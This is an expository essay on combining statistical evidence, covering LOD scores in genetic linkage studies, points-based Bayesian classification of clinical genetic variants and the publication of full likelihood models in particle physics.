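Even if a gene and a marker never separate, it takes ten informative births to reach a score of 3, and few families are that large. In *Sequential Tests for the Detection of Linkage* (1955), the geneticist Newton Morton therefore adapted a method from the statistician Abraham Wald. Researchers choose a recombination fraction to test and add each new family's score to a running total. If the total rises above 3, they declare linkage. If it falls below −2, they conclude that the true fraction is larger than the one they chose. Between those scores, they wait for more families, which can come from any laboratory. For one design based on pairs of siblings, Morton calculated that testing unlinked genes would take 67 pairs on average, compared with 214 for the best existing test with a fixed sample size.

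The 1/k bound on misleading likelihood ratios applies here too. For unlinked genes, the ratio reaches 1,000 at most once in 1,000 times, however often researchers check the total. Morton describes a 1947 test by J. B. S. Haldane and C. A. B. Smith that already relied on this bound. But the bound holds only when the records are complete, and Morton insisted that researchers report their data whether or not the data indicate linkage.

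Morton set the threshold as high as 3 because two genes picked at random are probably unlinked. Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes, and he put the prior probability that two genes lie on the same one at 5%. Of 1,000 random pairs of genes, about 50 would be linked and 950 unlinked. A conventional test at the 5% level would falsely indicate linkage for about 48 of the unlinked pairs, while Morton's test for a recombination fraction of 0.1 would do so for about one. His test would detect 39% of the linked pairs, or about 20, because it misses most genes that are far apart. True linkages would therefore outnumber false ones by about 20 to 1. In round numbers, this is the prior odds of a linkage close enough to detect, 1 to 50, multiplied by the threshold's likelihood ratio of 1,000.

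Some papers leave out the prior odds. *A recurrent F8 mutation (c.6046C>T) causing hemophilia A in 8% of northern Italian patients*, from 2015, uses Morton's test and explains a score of 3 as odds of 1,000 to 1 that the linkage did not arise by chance. That would be right only for a reader who started from even odds.

A score at a single recombination fraction also overstates the evidence for linkage in general, which is a composite hypothesis covering a range of fractions. For the two families with one recombinant in ten births each, the ratio at 0.1 is nearly 1,600. Morton thought the fractions of linked genes were distributed roughly evenly from zero to one half. Averaging the likelihood evenly over that range gives a Bayes factor of about 530, and with his 5% prior, the odds of linkage are 28 to 1.

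### Bipolar disorder in an Old Order Amish family

LOD scores worked very well for diseases that follow Mendel's laws. Researchers used them to locate the genes for Huntington's disease in 1983 and cystic fibrosis in 1985. In 1987 the psychiatrist Janice Egeland and her colleagues reported a linkage for bipolar disorder, then usually called manic depression, in an Old Order Amish family in Pennsylvania. *Mental Illness Theory--Study Raises Doubts* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reported that 19 of the family's 81 members had the illness and that all 19 shared a stretch of DNA on chromosome 11. The Amish suited such a study because they have large families, well-documented ancestry, and rules against alcohol and drugs, which often complicate psychiatric diagnosis.

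The finding lasted less than three years. Two relatives who had been healthy during the first study developed the illness, and neither had the shared stretch of DNA. *Re-evaluation of the linkage relationship* (Kelsoe, Ginns and colleagues, 1989) repeated the analysis with these diagnoses and several new family members, and found linkage much less probable. The geneticist Kenneth Kidd, who worked on both studies, told the Los Angeles Times that some evidence for linkage remained after the changed diagnoses, but that it was no longer statistically significant. The team also examined 31 more distant relatives, eight of whom had bipolar disorder or a related illness. This branch of the family showed no sign of the linkage, and including it allowed the team to exclude linkage.

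Two people can matter this much because each recombinant lowers the score sharply when a gene and a marker are close. At a recombination fraction of 0.05, a nonrecombinant adds 0.28 to the score and a recombinant subtracts 1.00. If every carrier developed the disease and nobody else did, turning two nonrecombinants into recombinants would lower the score by 2.6, which divides the likelihood ratio by about 360. Models of bipolar disorder usually allow for healthy carriers and ill noncarriers, so the drop is smaller.

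Kelsoe thought the original result might have been a statistical fluke, but he thought a second gene was perhaps more likely. The more distant relatives all descended from a Mennonite woman who had married into the family about a century earlier and had suffered from a mental illness. Law, Richard and colleagues (1992), in *Genetic linkage analysis of bipolar affective disorder in an Old Order Amish pedigree*, later repeated the laboratory tests on 81 family members and tried four rules for deciding who counted as ill. None gave significant evidence for linkage, but whether they could rule out a gene in that region depended on the rule. In the same year, Ginns, Egeland and colleagues, in *Update on the search for DNA markers linked to manic-depressive illness*, reported results for 169 members and more than 250 markers, with no score above 3.

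The usual threshold was also too low for this disease. Morton had excluded traits that don't depend on a single Mendelian gene, so he could assume in his prior that such a gene existed. Thompson notes that for a complex trait, researchers have to consider whether there is a gene to find as well as where it might be. A reader who thought there was a 10% chance that a single gene caused the illness in this family would start from odds of about 1 to 500 instead of 1 to 50. A score of 3 would then raise those odds only to 2 to 1.

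### Unknown models and maximised scores

Other psychiatric linkages fared no better. In *Full-Genome Scan for Linkage in 50 Families Segregating the Bipolar Affective Disease Phenotype*, Friddle, Koskela and colleagues (2000) count more than 50 studies since 1968 that searched for bipolar disorder genes. These studies had implicated more than 20 places in the genome, but researchers could confidently distinguish few of them from chance findings.

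To calculate a LOD score for a disease, researchers must assume how common the harmful gene variant is, whether one copy is enough to cause illness, and what share of carriers fall ill. A wrong assumption may not show up in family data. McGuffin and Huckle (1990), in *Simulation of Mendelism Revisited*, asked 249 medical students which of their relatives had also gone to medical school. The share among parents and adult siblings was 13.4%, about 61 times the rate in the general population. A recessive gene for attending medical school fitted the data as well as a more general single-gene model did, and it passed the usual test for Mendelian inheritance. Only the most demanding test rejected it, with a p-value just under 0.05. McGuffin and Huckle thought family culture was a far likelier explanation, but noted that their evidence for a major gene was arguably better than any for psychiatric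 disorders.

They also point out that a wrong model by itself is unlikely to produce a false linkage. The greater danger is that researchers miss a real linkage or wrongly exclude it. To avoid this, many tried several models and reported the highest score, which does make false linkages more common. If researchers try four models, unlinked genes can reach a score of 3 up to four times as often. *Performance comparison of two-point linkage methods using microsatellite markers flanking known disease locations* notes that maximising over more models raises the scores of linked and unlinked markers alike.

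Maximised scores also can't simply be added across papers, since one paper's best score may assume a dominant gene and another's a recessive one. To combine the studies, someone has to recalculate every score under the same model, using the original family trees, diagnoses and marker results. Researchers often did not share these. In 1988 the psychiatrist Hugh Gurling and his colleagues reported a linkage between schizophrenia and chromosome 5 in seven British and Icelandic families. A year later, the Los Angeles Times reported that five other laboratories had failed to find it in other families, and that Gurling had been unable to provide DNA from the families he studied.

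One remedy is to average over the unknown models instead of choosing the best. *Performance comparison* tests a statistic that does this, the posterior probability of linkage, which puts a prior on each part of the disease model. When the data come from several populations, the posterior for the recombination fraction from one becomes the prior for the next. This avoids multiplying Bayes factors that were each computed from the original prior. *Single-nucleotide polymorphism versus microsatellite markers in a combined linkage and segregation analysis of a quantitative trait* comes even closer to reporting an update. Its "L-score" is the posterior probability of linkage to a small region divided by the prior probability, so a score of 1 means the data were uninformative. A ratio of odds would be more useful to readers with different priors. If the data raise a probability from 2% to 20%, the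 L-score is 10, but a reader who started at 50% can't multiply her probability by 10.

Better statistics could not make up for small samples. Friddle and colleagues searched the whole genome in their 50 families under four models, combining dominant or recessive inheritance with a narrow or broad definition of the illness. By then geneticists wanted a score of at least 3.3 in such a search, because testing so many locations makes a high score by chance more likely. No region reached a convincing score. Simulations showed that the study would probably have detected a gene responsible for the illness in half the families, but could easily have missed one responsible in a third. Friddle and colleagues concluded that the field needed at least several hundred families.

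### Association studies

Thompson dates the move away from likelihoods to the 1980s, when researchers had more DNA markers than they could easily analyse and little confidence in their disease models. Many turned to association tests, which check whether people with a disease carry a particular variant more often than expected. Genome-wide association studies run this test on hundreds of thousands or millions of variants, usually in unrelated people with and without the disease. They require no family trees and far fewer assumptions about inheritance.

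These studies did find variants associated with bipolar disorder. *Genomic View of Bipolar Disorder Revealed by Whole Genome Sequencing in a Genetic Isolate* cites several, including one from a meta-analysis of more than 13,600 people, but adds that each explains only a very small part of why the illness runs in families. Effects this small would be almost impossible to detect by following a marker through a few dozen families.

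For each variant, an association study typically reports an estimate of how much one copy changes the log odds of disease, along with its standard error. Suppose one study estimates 0.10 with a standard error of 0.03, and another estimates 0.06 with a standard error of 0.02. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared standard error gives a combined estimate of 0.072 with a standard error of 0.017. Researchers can do this without the original data and without agreeing on whether the gene is dominant.

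Readers can translate the result into something like a LOD score, because an estimate and its standard error approximate a likelihood function in samples this large. If the estimate lies z standard errors from zero, the highest base-10 log likelihood ratio against no effect is z²/4.6. For the combined estimate this is 4.1, which is above Morton's threshold but below the one usually used in association studies. That threshold, a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁸, corresponds to 6.5, or a likelihood ratio of nearly three million for the best-fitting effect. It is stricter because association studies test far more variants than Morton tested pairs of genes, and any one variant has a much smaller prior probability of affecting the disease than two genes have of being linked.

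Many research groups release their estimates for every variant they tested, including the large majority that show no association. This comes close to meeting Morton's demand that researchers report all their data, and it greatly reduces publication bias. Pooled estimates can still be wrong if two studies share participants or define the disease differently. The estimates are also of little use for interpreting a rare variant in a single patient, so clinical geneticists add up points of evidence instead.

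## Classifying genetic variants by adding points of evidence

Each person's genome differs from the reference human sequence at about five million places, and nearly all of these variants are harmless. When a patient seems to have a genetic disease, a laboratory has to decide whether one of the patient's variants is the cause. A mistake can harm the patient and also their relatives, because doctors often test relatives for the same variant and change their care based on the result.

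A single study seldom settles the question. *ACGS Best Practice Guidelines for Variant Classification in Rare Disease 2024* (Durkie, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence that British laboratories gather. Scientists check how common the variant is in population databases, one of which covers 807,162 people, and whether it accompanies the disease in families. They also look for published assays of the altered protein and run programs that predict damage. They rarely find much. *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% of the more than four million variants in ClinVar, a public database, were each submitted by a single laboratory, so most have probably been found in just one person.

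### Verbal labels that nearly follow Bayes' rule

In 2015 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology published guidelines that laboratories in many countries adopted. The guidelines list 28 criteria and label evidence of harm as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. Rules for combining the evidence then put the variant into one of five classes: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign or benign. For example, one strong and one moderate piece of evidence make a variant likely pathogenic, and so do three moderate ones. The guidelines define "likely pathogenic" as more than 90% certain to cause disease, but they don't assign numbers to the evidence labels.

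The committee did not consider Bayes' rule when it wrote these rules. *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework* (Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2018) showed that 16 of the 18 combinations are still consistent with it. In many of the rules, two pieces of evidence from one level can replace one piece from the level above. Independent pieces of evidence each multiply the odds by some factor, so the factor for each level must be the square of the factor for the level below. Tavtigian and colleagues then assumed a prior probability of 10%. Raising it to 90% requires multiplying the odds by 81, which the usual combinations for "likely pathogenic" do if very strong evidence multiplies the odds by 350.

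| Label | Multiplies the odds by | Points | Probability after this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2.08 | 1 | 19% |
| Moderate | 4.33 | 2 | 32% |
| Strong | 18.7 | 4 | 68% |
| Very strong | 350 | 8 | 97% |

In one of the two exceptions, a variant with two strong pieces of evidence is classified as pathogenic under the 2015 rules, although its probability of being pathogenic is only 97.5%, short of the 99% that Tavtigian and colleagues require for that class. In the other, a variant with one very strong and one moderate piece of evidence is classified only as likely pathogenic, although its probability is 99.4%.

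This close fit shows that the committee was consistent, but it doesn't confirm that strong evidence multiplies the odds by 18.7. That figure comes from the committee's own rules and thresholds, not from counts of how often such evidence turns up for harmful and harmless variants.

The points in the table come from *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020), by the same group. They are proportional to log odds, so laboratories can add them as linkage researchers add LOD scores. A variant needs six points to be classified as likely pathogenic and ten to be classified as pathogenic. Evidence that a variant is harmless counts as negative points. This solves a problem with the 2015 rules, under which any conflict in the evidence could leave a variant classified as uncertain.

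Suppose a sick child has a rare variant, and a published assay shows that the altered protein doesn't work. This is strong evidence, worth 4 points. The variant is missing from the population databases, which adds 1 point, and a computer program predicts damage, which adds another. The total is 6 points:

1/9 × 18.7 × 2.08 × 2.08 = 9

The prior odds of 1 to 9 have become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. The laboratory then tests the parents, confirms that they are the biological parents, and finds that neither has the variant. A new mutation in a child with a matching disease is strong evidence, so the total rises to 10 points. The combined factor is now about 1,514, the odds are 168 to 1, and the probability is 99.4%. The 10 points correspond to a LOD score of 3.2, just above Morton's threshold.

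Switching from the combining rules to points changes few results. *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* (2026) applied points to 6,606 variants that expert panels had classified, and 299 (4.5%) moved to another class. Of the 1,773 pathogenic variants, 79 fell to likely pathogenic and 43 to uncertain.

### Measuring what a piece of evidence is worth

Researchers can check the weights against variants whose effects are known. If a result occurs in 30% of harmful variants and 1.5% of harmless ones, its likelihood ratio is 20, regardless of the label a committee gave it.

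In *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) studied 13 computer programs that predict whether a changed amino acid will damage a protein. They estimated how much each range of a program's scores should change the odds that a variant is harmful. The 2015 guidelines had treated such predictions as supporting evidence at most, and only when several programs agreed. Pejaver and colleagues used 11,834 variants that ClinVar listed as harmful or harmless, leaving out those they knew the programs' developers had used for training. Most programs could provide supporting evidence for or against harm, and several could provide strong evidence at extreme scores. The estimates may still be partly circular, because the laboratories that classified these variants may have consulted the same programs.

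Other criteria have also turned out to have the wrong weight. The 2015 guidelines count another disease-causing variant at the same position in the protein as moderate evidence, but *Evaluating the use of paralogous protein domains to increase data availability* (2023) found that the data justify counting it as strong. The paper also argues for using likelihood ratios directly, because a tiny change in a score can move evidence from one label to another. On the original scale, a ratio of 19 counts as strong and keeps nearly all its value, but a ratio of 18 counts as moderate and is treated as 4.33. *The PS4-likelihood ratio calculator* (2024) avoids this problem when comparing patients with healthy people. It converts the counts into a likelihood ratio and takes the logarithm to base 2.08, so a ratio of 18 becomes 3.9 points.

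Some expert panels now calibrate the criteria for a single gene. Fortuno, Frone and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative, Bayesian-Informed Approach to Gene-Specific Variant Classification*, did so for TP53, a gene whose harmful variants cause a high risk of cancer from infancy. Their new rules put 93% of 43 test variants in a clinically useful class. Patients welcome clearer results, but a rule that leaves fewer variants uncertain isn't necessarily more accurate.

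### When two criteria count the same fact

Adding points is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent among harmful variants and among harmless ones. The child's variant received 4 points from an assay and 1 from a computer prediction, and both concern damage to the protein. If the prediction adds no information beyond the assay result, the first total should have been 5 points instead of 6. The probability that the variant is harmful is then 81%, and it is classified as uncertain.

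The error can be much larger. *ClinGen guidance for use of the PP1/BS4 co-segregation and PP4 phenotype specificity* (Biesecker, Byrne and colleagues, 2023) discusses cystinosis, a recessive disease with only one known gene. (ClinGen is an American-led consortium that writes detailed rules for applying the guidelines.) Genetic testing finds two harmful variants in that gene, one on each copy, in about 96% of patients with typical cystinosis. If a new patient has one unfamiliar variant on each copy, the diagnosis is good evidence that both are harmful, and the guidance allows 5 points for it.

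Now suppose the patient has three siblings with cystinosis who all carry the same two variants. The probability should stay at 81%, because siblings with cystinosis will share the faulty copies of the gene whichever variant on those copies causes the disease. A sibling inherits the same two copies of a gene by chance one time in four, so someone who mistakenly counted the three siblings as new evidence would multiply the odds by 64, which is worth more than 5 points. Added to the 5 points for the diagnosis, this would classify each variant as pathogenic, with a probability above 99%.

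Whether two criteria overlap can depend on the disease. Cockayne syndrome can result from variants in either of two genes, so affected siblings provide evidence about which gene is responsible. ClinGen addresses overlap by limiting the diagnosis and family evidence to a combined 5 points, one short of "likely pathogenic". The limit also helps avoid blaming a harmless variant that is inherited with a harmful one nearby. Geneticists once presumed that a variant in the cystic fibrosis gene caused the disease, but the cause was a nearby deletion inherited with it.

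Panels have written similar rules for other criteria. Fortuno and colleagues don't count healthy carriers of a TP53 variant as evidence that it fails to follow the disease in a family, because another criterion may already have counted them. *Automated patch clamp data improve variant classification and penetrance stratification* (2025), on a heart-rhythm gene, caps the combined points from computer predictions and location in a mutation hotspot at 4. Caps like this limit double counting, but they don't remove it below the cap, and they can discard genuine evidence above it.

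### The version 4.0 draft and its pilot

The two organisations behind the 2015 guidelines are preparing version 4.0 with ClinGen and the College of American Pathologists. The new version keeps the five classes but replaces the combining rules with points, and it uses flow diagrams to guide the people who assess the evidence. Laner (2026), in *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification*, lists avoiding double counting among the new version's goals. In ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a draft data format for the new standard, each branch of the evidence has a maximum number of points. In one example, observations of affected people add up to 5.5 points but count as 5.

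The standard is still a draft. According to ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026), a third round of testing began on 14 July 2026, and ClinGen warns that its online calculator is not for clinical use.

In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues report an earlier round with 30 variants, which received an average of 26 classifications each. For 28 of them, more than 90% of the classifications agreed on whether the variant was harmful, harmless or uncertain, with the "likely" classes merged into the definite ones. Agreement was lowest for a deletion with an expected score of 7, which 16 curators called likely pathogenic and ten called uncertain. The pilot shows that curators can apply the rules consistently when they receive the same supporting evidence. It doesn't test whether they would find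 the same papers, or whether nine in ten variants with 6 points cause disease.

The curators could also object to the class that the points produced, and 42% did so for two variants with a total of −1, which version 4.0 classes as likely benign. Their objection is understandable, because the scheme starts every variant at a 10% probability of being pathogenic, which is also the upper limit for "likely benign". Even the weakest evidence of harmlessness therefore puts a variant in that class. It lowers the probability to 5%, but most of the confidence in that result comes from the prior. The British guidelines avoid this by requiring at least two criteria for a variant to leave the uncertain class.

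### A prior that users don't see

Tavtigian and colleagues justify the 10% prior with a typical gene panel test, which might find ten variants in relevant genes, one of them the cause. The prior is also close to the measured share of harmful variants among certain types in the breast cancer genes BRCA1 and BRCA2. In any case, a prior below 10% would conflict with the 2015 rules, under which a variant with no evidence either way is classed as uncertain, meaning its probability of being harmful is between 10% and 90%.

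The right prior may well be lower than 10%. Pejaver and colleagues estimated that 4.4% of rare amino acid changes in known disease genes are harmful, and Mighton and colleagues point out that variants found in people without symptoms or a family history are less likely to be harmful than those found in patients. On the original scale, a variant with 6 points has a 90% probability of being harmful if the prior is 10%, but 79% if the prior is 4.4% and 45% if it is 1%.

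Pejaver and colleagues used a lower prior, so they raised the likelihood ratios required for the four labels to 2.4, 5.8, 33.5 and 1,124 to reach the same thresholds. A likelihood ratio of 20 is therefore strong evidence on the 2018 scale but only moderate on theirs. The number of points a ratio earns depends on the prior, even though the ratio doesn't. A laboratory that adds points from both scales is combining points that represent different likelihood ratios.

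*Fitting a naturally scaled point system* acknowledges that "a narrow range of prior probabilities is locked in" and that the Bayesian basis of the system is "inapparent". Someone who adds 4, 1 and 1 and looks up the class never sees the prior, so has no reason to ask whether 10% suits the case. The laboratory can fix this by reporting the points, because the prior affects only the thresholds. A doctor who knows the scale can then combine the total with a different prior, which the words "likely pathogenic" alone don't allow. The British guidelines recommend listing the criteria and their strengths in an appendix to the clinical report, but leave the points optional.

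### Who assigns the odds

Curators, rather than the scientists who publish the evidence, usually decide how far it should move the odds. A paper might report that a variant reduces a protein's activity by 80%, and a curator later decides how many points to give that result. The 2015 guidelines gave little detail on how to judge assays of protein function, and this became a major source of disagreement between laboratories. Brnich, Abou Tayoun and colleagues (2019) therefore set out rules for weighing these assays in *Recommendations for application of the functional evidence PS3/BS3 criterion*.

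Leaving the job to curators has an advantage, because only someone with the whole file can see that two papers describe the same family or that two criteria count the same fact. But curators also make mistakes. Laner describes a variant that someone had classified as likely pathogenic on 2 points of evidence, which correspond to a 32% probability that it is pathogenic.

Laner's first rule is to look for the evidence behind another person's classification and never adopt it uncritically. Durkie and colleagues likewise tell laboratories to classify variants independently of published classifications. This is close to Yudkowsky's reason for keeping posteriors out of papers. The 2015 guidelines broke this rule by giving credit when a reputable source called a variant pathogenic. A second laboratory could then collect the same 6 points of evidence as the first, add a point for the first laboratory's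 conclusion, and reach 7.

Some authors now convert their own results into points or likelihood ratios. *An integrated, scaled approach to resolve TSC2 variants of uncertain significance* (2026) assigns between −2 and 4 points to results from its own assays. *Bayesian Integration of Tumor Mutational Signatures and Somatic Features Refines Pathogenicity Assessment* (2026) gives likelihood ratios for tumour data that bear on inherited variants in DNA-repair genes. The ratios are more useful to other laboratories because they can convert them to points on whichever scale they use. Curators still have to check that the same tumour isn't already counted elsewhere in the file.

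## Particle physics and the publication of full likelihoods

Clinical geneticists limit double counting by capping points. Particle physicists have a more exact way to handle evidence that overlaps between papers, but it requires publishing much more than an estimate and its error. They agreed in 2000 to publish likelihoods, but didn't begin publishing them in full until nearly two decades later.

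### The agreement of January 2000

In January 2000, physicists and a few statisticians met at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to discuss confidence limits. An experiment that fails to find a new particle usually reports such a limit, for example that the particle, if it exists, is heavier than a certain mass "at 95% confidence". The participants argued at length about the nature of probability, but they agreed that experiments should publish their likelihood functions. D'Agostini writes in *Minimum Bias Legacy of Search Results* that this agreement was unanimous and was the workshop's only generally accepted conclusion.

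In a paper posted in January 2002, one physicist complained that experiments were not publishing the information needed to combine their results. The paper was based on a talk he gave the previous October, when physicists were reviewing the results of two colliders that had finished running. He had once tried to combine searches for signs that electrons are made of smaller parts. Each search reported a lower limit on an energy scale, Λ, and a higher limit meant a stronger exclusion. If an experiment estimates 1/Λ² as e, with standard error s, the usual 95% limit on Λ is 1/√(1.64s + e). Suppose two experiments are equally precise, but one estimates e as exactly zero and the other, by chance, gets an estimate 1.5 standard errors below zero. The second experiment's limit is 3.4 times as high. Physicists tended to regard the highest limit as making the others obsolete, so a lucky experiment could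 displace a more precise one. If the papers had given e and s, anyone could have averaged the results.

Limits were also easy to misread. In D'Agostini's 1998 survey, most particle physicists took a 95% lower limit on a particle's mass to mean a 95% chance that the mass was higher. In 2000, a spokesperson for the experiments at LEP, CERN's collider at the time, said a hint of the Higgs boson at 115 GeV (a unit of mass) had a 6 in 1,000 chance of being background. The spokesperson was presenting a p-value as the probability of a hypothesis. Physicists later found the Higgs boson at 125 GeV.

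Although D'Agostini is a Bayesian, he proposed that these experiments publish the likelihood alone, without a posterior. If a particle is too heavy for the collider to produce, the data contain only background events, so all such masses fit the data equally well, and the likelihood levels off at high masses instead of falling to zero. The posterior then depends heavily on how much prior probability a reader gives to heavy particles. He suggested that the likelihood might be rescaled so that an undetectably heavy particle gets a value of 1. Each value on the curve is then the likelihood ratio of that mass against a particle too heavy to detect, like a LOD score before taking the logarithm.

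Some people told D'Agostini that he was naive and that experiments would never publish their likelihoods, for two reasons. First, publishing a likelihood commits physicists to much more than publishing a limit that resembles everybody else's. Second, the specialists who combined results already used likelihoods among themselves, and feared losing their privileged position if any student could combine results too. D'Agostini hoped that the real reason was inertia.

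### Combining channels to find the Higgs boson

The specialists' skills became essential at CERN's next collider, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), where the ATLAS and CMS collaborations discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. A Higgs boson decays almost immediately, in one of several ways, and physicists needed the evidence from all of them. This was possible only by combining likelihoods, according to *HS3* (Burgard, Schulz and colleagues, 2026). The CMS model for the discovery has 672 parameters and divides the data into 102 channels, according to *Status and Prospects of the HEP Statistical Inference Ecosystem* (Galli, 2026).

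Only a few of those parameters are of interest in themselves, such as the rate at which Higgs bosons appear compared with the rate that theory predicts. The others are nuisance parameters. They describe, for example, how well the detector measures energy and how many background events to expect. Physicists estimate many of them from separate calibration data, so the likelihood has two parts:

likelihood = probability of the main data, given all parameters × probability of the calibration data, given the nuisance parameters

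The second part prevents the fit from accounting for a surplus of events with an absurd calibration. It contains constraint terms, each of which ties one nuisance parameter to its calibration.

Physicists stored models and data in files called RooWorkspaces so that they could merge channels. ATLAS and CMS later exchanged these files to make joint measurements of the Higgs boson, but did not release them to the public. Physicists at earlier colliders had also combined likelihoods, but with much more difficulty.

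### Two experiments with one calibration

A small example shows why they exchanged whole models instead of multiplying their published results. Suppose an established theory predicts that a quantity is 100 and a rival theory predicts 110. Experiment A measures 108 and experiment B measures 112, each with a random error of 3. Both rely on the same reference instrument, whose calibration has a standard error of 4, and any error in that calibration shifts both measurements equally. The total standard error of each experiment is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

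Let μ be the true value and θ the amount by which the instrument reads too high. Leaving out constants, the natural logarithms of the two likelihoods are:

A: −(108 − μ − θ)²/18 − θ²/32

B: −(112 − μ − θ)²/18 − θ²/32

The last term in each line is the constraint term from the calibration.

Suppose each paper prints only its profile likelihood, which sets θ to whatever value fits best for each μ. The logarithms of the two likelihoods are then −(108 − μ)²/50 and −(112 − μ)²/50. A reader who adds them, which multiplies the likelihoods, gets a standard error of 3.5 and a ratio of 55 to 1 for the rival theory. But at μ = 100, A's likelihood is calculated with the instrument reading 5.1 too high, and B's with the same instrument reading 7.7 too high.

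Requiring θ to be the same in both lines doesn't solve the problem. The constraint term still appears twice, as if two teams had calibrated the instrument independently, and the ratio is still 55 to 1. The reader has to delete one copy:

−(108 − μ − θ)²/18 − (112 − μ − θ)²/18 − θ²/32

| Evidence | Standard error | Likelihood ratio, 110 against 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment A alone | 5.0 | 3.3 |
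| Experiment B alone | 5.0 | 16 |
| Profile likelihoods multiplied | 3.5 | 55 |
| Full models, calibration entered once | 4.5 | 11 |

The correct ratio is lower than the ratio from B alone, because A's lower reading suggests that B's reading was high by chance. The gap between the two methods grows with the number of experiments. For a hundred experiments that use this instrument, multiplying the profile likelihoods would give a standard error of 0.5, but the correct standard error cannot be below 4.

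Ignoring a shared error can also hide a disagreement. The calibration error cancels out of the difference between A and B, so the standard error of that difference is 4.2. A reader who treats all the errors as independent would put it at 7.1.

In an example this simple, estimates would have been enough if both papers had split the error into its two parts and said which one they shared. In a real analysis, the error can have hundreds of parts, and papers often omit them. *Publishing statistical models* (Cranmer, Kraml and colleagues, 2021) describes the trouble this causes for physicists who use LHC data to study the inner structure of the proton. Some papers give only a total for the systematic errors (those that, like a faulty calibration, affect many measurements together), without saying how they are correlated. The physicists then have to treat these errors as independent, which makes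 the data less informative.

### Readable files

In the late 2010s, the workspaces still weren't public, and Burgard and colleagues list several obstacles. The files were binary and worked only with ROOT, the field's own software, and nobody could be sure that future versions would read them. The models were so large that physicists worried about outsiders misusing them. Analysts also often made late changes, such as dropping minor uncertainties, that the equations in their papers didn't reflect.

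A small program called pyhf removed the first obstacle for the many analyses that sort events into histograms. It stores the model and the data together in JSON, a plain-text format that people can read and most programming languages can process. ATLAS began publishing likelihoods in this form in 2019. Many of its analysts already used pyhf, so they had nothing to convert.

Delay led to the loss of necessary knowledge, because much of it was in the heads of doctoral students. When they graduated, they took with them their familiarity with how the likelihoods were built, according to Symmetry's *ATLAS releases full orchestra of analysis instruments*, and the loss could be permanent. *Reinterpretation and preservation of data and analyses in HEP* (Butterworth, Kraml and colleagues, 2025) reports that some searches from the LHC's first two periods of operation can no longer be reproduced, even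 inside ATLAS and CMS.

Theorists soon began using the files to test their own theories. A search for a new particle usually tests a few simple versions of a theory. With a pyhf file, a theorist can replace the signal that ATLAS assumed with the event counts that her own version predicts. Before, she would have had to approximate the likelihood from the published counts. Without knowing how the background errors in different groups of events were related, she would normally have used only the most sensitive group. Cranmer and colleagues compare the two methods on three ATLAS searches. In all three, outsiders using the full likelihoods could rule out clearly more versions of the theory than they could with the best single group, and their limits were closer to ATLAS's own. Theorists have also used published top-quark likelihoods in fits that combine many measurements, as in *Staying on Top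 of SMEFT-Likelihood Analyses* (2023).

### What each kind of file permits

Cranmer and colleagues argue that experimental collaborations should routinely publish their full statistical models. They distinguish these from likelihood functions and profile likelihoods, which are less useful for combining results.

A profile likelihood is compact and lets readers compare any values of the quantity of interest. It is also more accurate than a bell curve when events are few. For example, the LHCb experiment measures how often a certain particle decays to muons compared with electrons. It detects few of the electron decays, and their number is in the denominator, so the error on the ratio is lopsided. Experiments have published profile likelihoods for this ratio, but many theorists still use a bell curve.

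Profile likelihoods are hard to combine when the measurements behind them share sources of error. ATLAS published tables of profile likelihoods for three of the ways in which a Higgs boson decays. Outsiders used them to reproduce ATLAS's results for each decay almost exactly, but they couldn't reproduce the combined result. Each table already included the constraint terms for the shared errors, so combining the tables counted those terms more than once.

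A likelihood function over all the parameters includes the nuisance parameters explicitly. But if it is published as a single numerical function, such as a neural network trained to imitate the original, readers can't isolate and remove a duplicated constraint term. Such a network can still be convenient for studying one result. In one test with 83 parameters, the network was about 10 megabytes and ran at least a hundred times faster than the original calculation.

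The full statistical model gives the probability of any data the experiment might have recorded, and it keeps the terms separate. Readers can therefore delete duplicate terms, replace the signal or update a calibration. They can also simulate repetitions of the experiment, which is often necessary to calculate p-values. A reader with only the likelihood function for the coin flips HHHHHT could not calculate the p-value under either stopping plan. Cranmer and colleagues recommend publishing the full model with the observed data, and likelihoods in addition.

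### How many analyses have public likelihoods

By mid-2021, ATLAS had published eight full models on HEPData, the field's main database of results, according to Cranmer and colleagues. Burgard and colleagues cite 14 later ATLAS analyses with public likelihoods, bringing the total to at least 22.

CMS started later. In December 2023 it decided to release the models of all forthcoming analyses by default, according to CMS Open Data Workshop's *The CMS Combine statistical analysis and combination software*. The first model it released was the one behind its discovery of the Higgs boson, and anyone can now download and run it. *Publishing full statistical models of CMS physics analyses* (Sekmen, 2025) reports that the collaboration also made its statistical software open source.

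This history gives some support to D'Agostini's guess about inertia. ATLAS began publishing once its analysts had a format that made it easy, which suggests that the effort required had been a bigger obstacle than professional jealousy. But a readable format can't be the whole explanation, because CMS publishes its models in formats that still depend on its own software, along with the commands needed to run them. For CMS, the change of policy was probably more important.

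Even simpler data are often missing. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of LHC Exotic Physics Results* (2026) needed the numbers behind 393 plots from 55 publications, and HEPData had them for only 231 (59%). Some entries didn't match the plots on the collaborations' public pages.

### Misuse, and disagreement about priors

The fear that outsiders would misuse the files seems to have been exaggerated. Burgard and colleagues write that none of the expected problems, such as false discoveries, materialised. They aren't neutral, since one helped create pyhf and all want more likelihoods published, and they don't describe any systematic search for errors. But a false claim of a new particle based on a public ATLAS likelihood would have attracted a lot of attention. The errors that Cranmer and colleagues document mostly arose instead when outsiders had to guess at information that experiments had left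 out. In one case, a wrong assumption about how efficiently CMS detected different kinds of events was enough to produce a wrong likelihood.

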